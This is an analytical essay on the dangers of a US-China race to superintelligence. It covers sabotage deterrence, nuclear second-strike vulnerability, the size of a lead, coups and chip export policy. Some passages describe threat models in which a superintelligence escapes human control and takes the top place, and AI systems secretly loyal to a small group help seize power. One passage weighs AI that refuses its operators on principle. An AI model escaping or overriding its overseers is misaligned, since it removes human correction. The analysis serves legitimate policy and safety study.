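# The Dangers of an AI Race Between Great Powers When No Threat of Sabotage Restrains It

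## What an AI race between great powers is

An AI race between great powers is a competition in which rival states speed up AI development mainly because each fears that the other will be first to build AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled people, or go well beyond it. The rivals are usually taken to be the United States and China. Some analysts believe that the first country to control such AI could dominate every other, and a government that believes this has a reason to hurry. Critics of racing think the hurry is itself dangerous, even for the country that comes first.

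### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition in *Against racing to AGI*, which requires AI to match the most competent people in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI. A few researchers say AGI already exists, though that depends partly on the definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and they note that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

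Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The goals need not be good, so an AI that faithfully helps a dictator counts as aligned. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions.

### When competition becomes a race

Under the definition above, a competition is a race because of the competitors' motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that a state races to AGI if it bases its decisions about advanced AI primarily on the goal of getting there before anyone else. Such a state therefore avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Neither behavior proves that a state is racing, since a government can dislike regulation for many reasons.

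A race also needs a finish line, which ordinary economic competition lacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no GDP race. The United States and China may each want the larger economy, but no level of output ends the contest, and the country that is behind this year can catch up later. In an AI race, the supposed finish line is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, including nuclear-armed ones. If no such advantage were possible, coming second would be much less frightening. But governments that believe it is possible can start racing even if they are wrong.

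A build-up of AI weapons is also different from a race to AGI. Two armies that buy growing numbers of AI-guided drones are competing in arms, but both can keep buying for decades, and neither needs AI that can do most of what people do. A country could be heavily involved in one contest without taking part in the other. Each contest can still intensify the other. General AI systems could speed up weapons research, and rivalry over drones adds to the tension under which governments decide about AGI.

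### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even though neither wants to dominate the other. In the classic account of how this happens, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Within a country, people can protect themselves in harmless ways, such as putting bars on their windows, without alarming their neighbors. States have fewer options of that kind, and no authority above them can enforce their promises. A government that sincerely wants peace also can't bind its successors to want the same.

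Jervis's main example is naval. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any other country's coast, block its trade or cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring British troops any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that Germany's trade and colonies were already vulnerable to British ships.

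The severity of the dilemma depends most on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Arguments for racing to superintelligence rely on the same reasoning. If a rival's lead of a few months could become permanent, a state has no such margin, and waiting looks reckless.

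The dilemma eases if defence is easier than attack, or if outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same software and machines serve civilian and military ends. A data centre that runs chatbots for office workers can also train a model that finds holes in a rival's military networks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American officials see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Before 1914, an admiral could count a rival's battleships. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted that way, and that assessments of what a given system can do are often badly wrong.

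A race is defined by motive, which a rival cannot see. A government that expands its AI industry purely to raise productivity may look the same from abroad as one that is seeking dominance. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and the balance between them is neutral. If that is right, even a government that does not seek dominance will find it difficult to reassure its rivals about AI.

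The security dilemma is a limited explanation because, in its pure form, it assumes that both states are content with what they have. If one of them intends to use AI to subdue the other, its rival's fear is justified, and reassurance would mislead it. The German navy shows that a real case can involve both mistaken fear and hostile intent.

### Sabotage deterrence

If each side fears the other's success, each can threaten to prevent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states could restrain one another in this way, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A plainer name is sabotage deterrence. States hold back because their rivals threaten to disable any AI project aimed at dominance.

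Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to act, because its own survival is in danger whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control of a very powerful one. Its options range from covertly tampering with a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. They hope that a government that foresees this will not attempt a monopoly in the first place. They describe this standoff partly as something states will drift into anyway, and they want governments to make it safer by talking to each other, observing each other's projects, preparing means of sabotage that stop short of war, and putting data centres far from cities.

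Critics doubt that anyone would believe the threat of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state which reached superintelligence before the attack could block it, so the threat would be weakest when it mattered most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect milder forms of sabotage to become less effective too. A project with state protection, and with AI systems continuously fixing its security flaws, might become very hard to hack. The remaining option would be to fire missiles at a nuclear power. They also think sabotage could delay progress but probably not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on a few giant data centres.

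A threat of sabotage also needs a clear trigger. Nuclear retaliation has one, because it responds to an attack. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, with no single step that would obviously justify starting a war. A red line deters only if both sides recognise it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, also treats the red lines as a weak point because they are unclear and nobody can properly monitor them.

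Even with an agreed line, rivals may not know who has crossed it. Governments can count chips, computing power and data centres, but these are only rough measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with far less money and equipment than American companies were using, partly thanks to better algorithms. According to AI Frontiers, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Research is spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who monitors a rival's project is well placed to steal from it. A government that cannot tell whether a rival has crossed the line could miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project.

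Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who are proponents of deterrence, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely to come whether or not anyone plans for them. In their view, the choice is between chaotic threats and managed ones. This seems a fair reply to the worry about observation, because frightened governments with poor intelligence are dangerous under any doctrine. It is a weaker reply to the worry about credibility, because a state's strong wish to stop its rival's project changes little if it cannot do so without risking nuclear war.

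None of this shows that sabotage deterrence must fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves further study, and they decline to say whether it carries more or less risk of nuclear escalation than an AI race does. But the doubts are serious enough that governments might keep racing as though nobody had threatened sabotage. The dangers of such a race matter to supporters of deterrence too, because they would have to cite those dangers to justify threatening attacks on a nuclear-armed country.

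### Threats and attacks

A race without sabotage deterrence could still involve sabotage. To deter a rival, a government must make its threat known, openly or by clear signals, including what it will do and under which conditions. The policy works best if the threat never has to be carried out. But a frightened government that wants to wreck a rival's data centres before the rival pulls ahead gains nothing from a warning and benefits from surprise.

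If such an attack led to open fighting, it would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be much weaker relative to its rival later. A state can start one without a doctrine or prior announcement. Such a war could also happen under sabotage deterrence, if the threat failed to restrain the rival or if the attacker misread what it saw.

The comparison with nuclear weapons blurs this distinction. Mazarr argues that the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had much reason to try. In his view, MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike central. He would rather see Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each disperses and hardens its own. Such promises would withdraw the threat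 of attack but not remove the fear of falling behind, and he concedes that they would be too weak to solve the problem on their own.

### The argument from three risks

Rendall and colleagues argue that when no threat of sabotage restrains an AI race, a state that takes part runs three risks. It may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

The risk of losing is the simplest. At most one country can win a race for dominance, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. A race would also raise the risk of war by speeding up the automation of military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, and by leaving each side unsure how strong the other is and afraid that the balance of power is about to shift. States have gone to war over such fears before, so Rendall and colleagues regard both dangers as new versions of old ones.

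Loss of control has no real precedent in earlier arms races. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws money and people away from it, tempts developers to loosen restraints, and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. If the result is a superintelligence that nobody can correct or shut down, it matters little whose laboratory built it. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present world, in which no power stands above the others, with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top place instead.

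Unlike the risks of war and loss of control, the risk of losing is also used to argue for racing. People who favour racing say that a country should race because it might otherwise lose. Rendall and colleagues count this risk against racing, since a country cannot lose a race that never starts. Which reading is right depends on whether the rival would race anyway. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing, and they advise the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking the race it fears. If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, the case for holding back would have to rest on war and loss of control alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Rendall's two co-authors, take no position on what a state should do in that situation, and they do not think any country is in it.

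Trying to reduce one risk can increase the others. A government that speeds up to avoid losing has less time to make its AI safe, and if it gets well ahead, its rival has more reason to consider an attack. The risks also depend on different assumptions. If no AI could give a state a decisive advantage, losing the race would matter far less, and a war to prevent a rival's victory would make little sense, though a government that wrongly believed in the advantage might still fight one. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, because it depends on how capable and well aligned the AI is and on whether people can still stop it.

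## What the winner of the race could gain

A country could gain a great deal from AGI without being the first to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list faster economic growth, cures for diseases and better decision-making among the likely benefits, and a country that reached AGI a year after its rival could still get all of them. The case for racing therefore depends on the one benefit that only the winner could have, a decisive advantage over every other state.

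In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller distinguishes four ways people expect AI to provide such an advantage: weapons and cyberattacks that no other state could withstand, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

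*Superintelligence Strategy* reserves the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power grid and communications would do terrible harm, but the attacker would not have a strategic monopoly if the victim could still launch its nuclear missiles.

### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote this claim and accept it for the sake of argument. They then name two conditions that would have to hold for a decisive advantage to exist.

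To give a country a decisive lead, superintelligence would have to increase its military power extremely fast. If the gains came gradually, other states could build their own superintelligence and stay roughly level. They would also see early on where the project was heading and could interfere before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think a leading country is unlikely to pull away slowly over many years, because slow gains tend to spread across borders.

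The other condition is that the leader must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. A rival that can still destroy the leader's cities is not at the leader's mercy, however far its economy and army have fallen behind. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same volume, points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, 2 per cent of China's and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares war before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may bid more because it cares more about the outcome.

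Fearon concludes that even an enormous AI-driven economic boom would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Winning the race could still bring other gains. States without nuclear weapons would have less protection, and a nuclear state might not risk its cities over a marginal piece of territory. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such gains would matter a great deal to the people affected, but states have always hoped for them from new weapons, and the loser could try to catch up.

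### How AI might defeat a second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the threats to second-strike capability in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Lalwani said an attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down the missiles it fires back.

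#### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for sound. Winter-Levy said modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining many faint signals, such as noise from sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface.

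*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes what a full search system might look like. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of submarines at any hour and in any weather. Other satellites would use pulses of light, which can reach submarines down to about 200 metres when the sky is clear. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.

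Winter-Levy expects the submarines' owners to respond by jamming signals, playing recordings of submarines underwater as decoys, and keeping their real submarines in waters they can guard. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where no foreign navy could hunt them. Mobile launchers can hide in tunnels and under bridges, and decoys make the search harder. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist, who argued in a 2023 book that combining so much data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.

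Winter-Levy noted that the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and partly because they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found nine out of ten submarines would still fail to prevent retaliation.

#### Missile defence

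An attacker with good missile defences could miss a few of its rival's weapons and still intercept them after launch. The main obstacle has always been cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can defeat the system by building more missiles. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, because so much of the cost of aerospace is engineering, testing and paperwork. If an interceptor cost only $100,000, a country might put tens of thousands of them in orbit.

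Pimpale's figures are only illustrative, but they are not quite consistent. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale examines the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on production and operations and nearly all the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale also expects production to become cheaper, because the price of components includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost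 a few thousand. Cheaper production would bring the total reduction closer to tenfold, but Pimpale does not show that it would get all the way there.

Fearon's main answer is that countries can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. A country that feared its rival would build a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities in advance, or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Missiles are also getting harder to stop, since newer types can change course unpredictably.

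#### Command systems

A country whose leaders cannot reach their missile crews cannot retaliate, at least for a while. Fearon thinks this is fairly simple to defend against. Governments can physically disconnect their command systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Cutting communications would also usually only delay retaliation, he argues, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the links came back. Pimpale agrees that an outright takeover of these systems is unlikely. But he thinks AI could still confuse or delay a rival's early-warning system, while missiles fired at a low angle from nearby submarines could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

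An attacker could also target the leaders who would order nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes how a powerful state might take away a rival's power in slices, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, or use AI to manipulate the rival's leaders into holding back. Fearon admits that he does not know what anyone could do about AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He considers such AI fanciful, but says that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five worst problems.

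### How sure an attacker would have to be

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at the same time. It must prevent a launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, do the same to the mobile launchers, hit every silo, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. Nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale. Lalwani asked her interviewer to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and to consider whether he would believe it.

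A little algebra shows why certainty matters so much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is the value of the prize, I is the cost of making the attempt, π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails. Suppose that I is 1 unit and D, the damage from a nuclear war, is 100. With an even chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 102 units, more than the war would destroy. It would have to be worth about 12 at 90 per cent and only about 2 at 99 per cent. So an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent would greatly weaken deterrence, if the attacker had good reason to trust the estimate.

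Fearon does not think it could have good reason. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an event that has never happened, and there are no test data for estimating the odds. The essay on superintelligence and the second strike similarly argues that a country with a large technological lead probably could disarm a rival, but not with enough confidence to justify the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a far more alarming conclusion about AI because its model assumes that the first country to build AGI completely dominates the second, which then has no way to strike back. Fearon disputes this assumption. The model can show how states would behave if they believed in a decisive advantage, but it cannot show that one exists.

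Neither side has fully made its case. Pimpale gives reasons to think that the tools for a first strike could become much cheaper, but he has not shown that they would all work together on the first attempt against a rival trying to thwart them. Fearon shows that a rival would have many countermeasures, but not that they would be ready in time. His conclusion applies to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared. Moving submarines, hiding weapons and rebuilding a command network take years, and a state might not begin until it understood the danger. Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that do not adapt, and that restoring deterrence could be expensive and dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general John Shanahan says that a system that could reliably find missile submarines might erode a state's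 confidence in its power to retaliate, even if nobody attacked.

People can also say only so much about a machine far more intelligent than they are. Rendall and colleagues compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that no policy argument is possible if people may attribute any power they like to AI. Both points seem right to me, or at least neither refutes the other.

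### What a lead in time is worth

How prepared the rival is depends on how much time it has, which depends on the size of the lead. People usually measure an AI lead in months, but the amount of progress made in a month can vary widely. Suppose some measure of AI's abilities doubles every four months. A country four months ahead would then have AI that scores twice as high. That advantage is useful, but it seems too small to let the country rule the world.

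If AI takes over much of the work of AI research and makes it ten times faster, a leader with a four-month head start would make 40 months of progress, at the old pace, before its rival reached the point where the acceleration began. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that implies a similar rate for technology in general, with a century's worth of progress in ten years.

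| Speed of research | Progress in four months, at the old pace | Doublings | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| Three times faster | 12 months | 3 | 8 |
| Ten times faster | 40 months | 10 | 1,024 |

The last row shows why believers in a rapid feedback loop care so much about a few months. But it depends on the generous assumptions that the acceleration starts at once and lasts all four months, and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the multiple will be smaller. And a score a thousand times higher on an AI test does not mean a thousand times more military power.

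The winner of an AI race might need a wide lead to dominate its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest picturing AI as passing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing often write as though there were a single level at which a country could dominate everyone below, including a rival only one level behind, but there may be no such level.

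It is uncertain whether anyone can open such a gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner's argument that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, because additional data and computing power bring diminishing returns. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. But AI that discovers more efficient algorithms might let its owner keep advancing quickly even if returns to data and computing power shrink.

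Distillation also makes it difficult to measure today's gap between American and Chinese models. The obvious method is to count the months one country takes to match the score of the other's best model. If that takes eight months, and abilities double every four, the follower is two doublings behind. But a follower that distilled the leader's model may score nearly as well without being able to make the next advance itself. The comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test, and either country's best model may still be private. The size of the gap in published scores is therefore weak evidence of whether either country could pull away or dominate.

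### Spread, theft and production

Past technologies give some reason to doubt that an AI lead would quickly become a military one. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which find uses throughout an economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the history of these technologies suggests AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Such technologies spread gradually, and Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI did too, a country could stay competitive without being at the frontier. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, believing that China would be better at putting it to use.

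Unlike electricity, AI might help to invent its own successor, and if it improves itself fast enough, history may be a poor guide. Even so, somebody would still need to build any weapon it designed. Fearon stresses how much must happen before an army can use a new idea, including setting up factories and production lines, training, and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Robots could eventually do some of this work, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

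Production times can cancel out much of a lead. Suppose the winner needs three years to build and launch the satellites and interceptors for a first strike. A rival that reached the same level of AI four months later would have 32 months to use it to prepare a response. It could copy the satellites or hide its weapons better. A lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if the winner had something it could use almost immediately, such as a devastating cyberattack, or could prevent its rival from catching up. Fearon takes the first possibility seriously. He says an AI that could find every enemy intrusion into its own side's systems, while disabling the enemy's sensors and communications, could greatly strengthen conventional forces in the short run, though he does not know whether such an AI is realistic.

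Theft could shorten the winner's lead. The most valuable part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. They wrote in 2025 that observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and that the companies could not quickly reach level four or five. Katzke and Futerman add that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

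However, a stolen model lacks any improvements its original owner makes after the theft, and the thieves need enough computing power to run it and enough skill to improve it. If they got the weights a month after training ended, and research was going ten times faster than before, they would be behind by what used to be ten months of progress. That is two and a half doublings, or a factor of almost six. In a very fast race, a single theft might not be enough to keep a follower close, but regular theft probably would be.

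Together, these limits make a decisive advantage unlikely if AI develops gradually. They are less reassuring if progress is very rapid, because rivals need time to steal or copy the technology and develop new defences. Even then, the winner would have to build what its AI had designed and be confident that it could defeat nuclear retaliation.

### Who would hold the power

If a country won a decisive advantage and kept its AI under control, a few people would be giving the AI its orders. Katzke and Futerman say these people might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project, or part of the national security establishment. An AI that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower its own country's institutions, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed.

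Anyone who wants to seize power today needs other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order or tell a journalist about it. AI systems doing their work might never refuse. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn, as Fearon describes it, that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could create an AI workforce loyal only to them. That loyalty might be hard to detect, and the same people might also command armies of robots and drones.

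Even if Fearon is right that AI cannot bring world domination, it might still be powerful enough to end democracy in the country that builds it. A president who wanted to rule without elections would not need to find enemy nuclear submarines. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack protects a country from foreign conquest, but it doesn't protect the parliament or courts from the country's own executive.

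That weakens one of the most common reasons for wanting the United States to win. Katzke and Futerman agree with supporters of racing that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by Russia or China, but they object that the United States might not stay democratic after winning. Fearon argues more generally that if AI really conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them, and racing to get them would make little sense.

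Katzke and Futerman suggest that a takeover from within might be prevented if AI followed moral or constitutional principles that rank above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. This would help, but an AI that can refuse its commanders for good reasons might also refuse them for bad ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the dangers of runaway AI and of human misuse may be inversely related, so learning that AI is unlikely to seize power could make misuse by people more likely.

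Institutions could provide another check. A country could require several independent bodies to approve the most dangerous uses of its AI and let outside experts search the system for hidden loyalties. Katzke and Futerman are not sure that any such arrangement could bind people with so much power, and they think enlightened despotism might be the best available outcome. They may be too pessimistic, since they assume that one small group has an AI that nobody else in the country can match. If several American companies had similar systems, none could easily dominate the rest.

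A race would make these checks harder to set up. A racing government has reasons to hurry and to keep secrets, but democracies need time to pass laws, and the public cannot oversee a project it knows nothing about. To protect its lead from foreign spies, a government might also move the work into one closely guarded project, which would put the most powerful AI in even fewer hands.

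## Whether the United States and China are racing

The dangers of a race are much less pressing if the United States and China are not in one. American politicians often talk as if they are, but they use "the AI race" for several different contests. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) lists five: developing AGI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the world market for it, using it in the armed forces and intelligence services, and managing the risk of a large AI disaster. A country could compete hard in the last four without trying to be the first to build ASI. China's effort to put AI into its factories, for instance, would make sense even if its leaders thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

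### Signs of racing

Outsiders cannot observe a government's motive, so they have to look for signs of it. Rendall and colleagues look at secrecy and technology controls, and find less of both in AI than in the nuclear arms race. Two other signs would be a state programme to build ASI and a declared aim of building it first.

A declared aim is the easiest sign of a race to find and to fake. Politicians exaggerate rivalries to win votes, and a government that was racing might keep quiet about it. Restricting a rival's access to technology is better evidence because it costs money. A government that expected ASI to decide who dominates the world would be foolish to sell its rival the chips to build it, whatever the price.

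The Manhattan Project shows how these signs can mislead. The American government directed the work, spent about $2 billion on it and hid it even from most of Congress. It did not announce that it wanted an atomic bomb before Germany got one, since that would have alerted the Germans. But the project began out of fear of a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards such a weapon.

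But for most of the Manhattan Project, Germany was not racing. In 1942 German army officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the research continued only on a small scale. The Americans did not learn this until November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

The Americans kept building the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to make sure that Hitler did not have the bomb alone, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then American leaders wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, some were thinking about the Soviet Union, and they had a lot of spending to justify.

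A country can race against a rival that has already dropped out. It can also keep its programme, secrecy and speed after the fear that prompted them has gone. Evidence that the United States is racing is therefore little evidence that China is, and reassuring news about China might not slow the United States down.

### The United States

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was an explicit call to race, but it was only advice, and competing private companies still build the leading American models. The nearest thing to a state programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to help scientists at the national laboratories use AI in their research.

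The Trump administration published its own strategy, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It promises to remove regulations that slow American developers, as one would expect from a country in a race. But it defines the prize as having the world's largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This is mostly the contest for the world market that Jackson describes. The strategy does not set a goal of building superintelligence before China.

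President Trump has been blunter. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. His words could reflect a belief that AI will give the winner a decisive advantage, or just a view of AI as a very large industry.

Trump's choice of words makes his aims even harder to read. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence", and his officials now do the same. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), for example, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, calls chips for running ordinary AI "super intelligence (SI) chips". So when Trump says he is proud to lead the world in superintelligence, he is not claiming to have built ASI, and he may not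 be announcing any plan to build it.

American chip policy is better evidence of whether the country is racing than its leaders' speeches, but it has changed direction more than once. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policy by then was settling around the two aims of helping American companies pursue AGI and slowing China down. A government with both aims comes close to meeting the definition of a racing state.

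In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports around the world. Phenomenal World (2025) described a new priority of selling American chips, data storage and models to as many countries as possible. The administration also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently.

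Chinese companies could apparently rent better chips than they could buy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

In November 2026 the American government moved to stop this with a new rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips that are already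 installed, and it requires licences for many sales to Brazil and the same four Asian countries.

Washington may still be undecided despite the rule. The Commerce Department issued it but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which suggests a split inside the government, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The split is fairly public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, then added that China would in that case make its own.

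American leaders talk as if the United States is racing, but the country has only sometimes acted that way. The sales of 2025 and 2026 would be hard to explain if those leaders really believed that a few months' lead in AI could decide who dominates the world.

### China

China's official AI plans are ambitious, but they do not focus mainly on superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on the use of AI and calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. If the government expected superintelligence within a few years and thought it would settle the balance of power, it would probably have chosen a different target.

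Chinese leaders also speak about AI more cautiously than Trump does. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump at a meeting in November 2026 that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Diplomatic statements like this are easy to make. Stronger evidence against a race is that several of China's best developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including Americans, whereas the Manhattan Project kept its designs secret.

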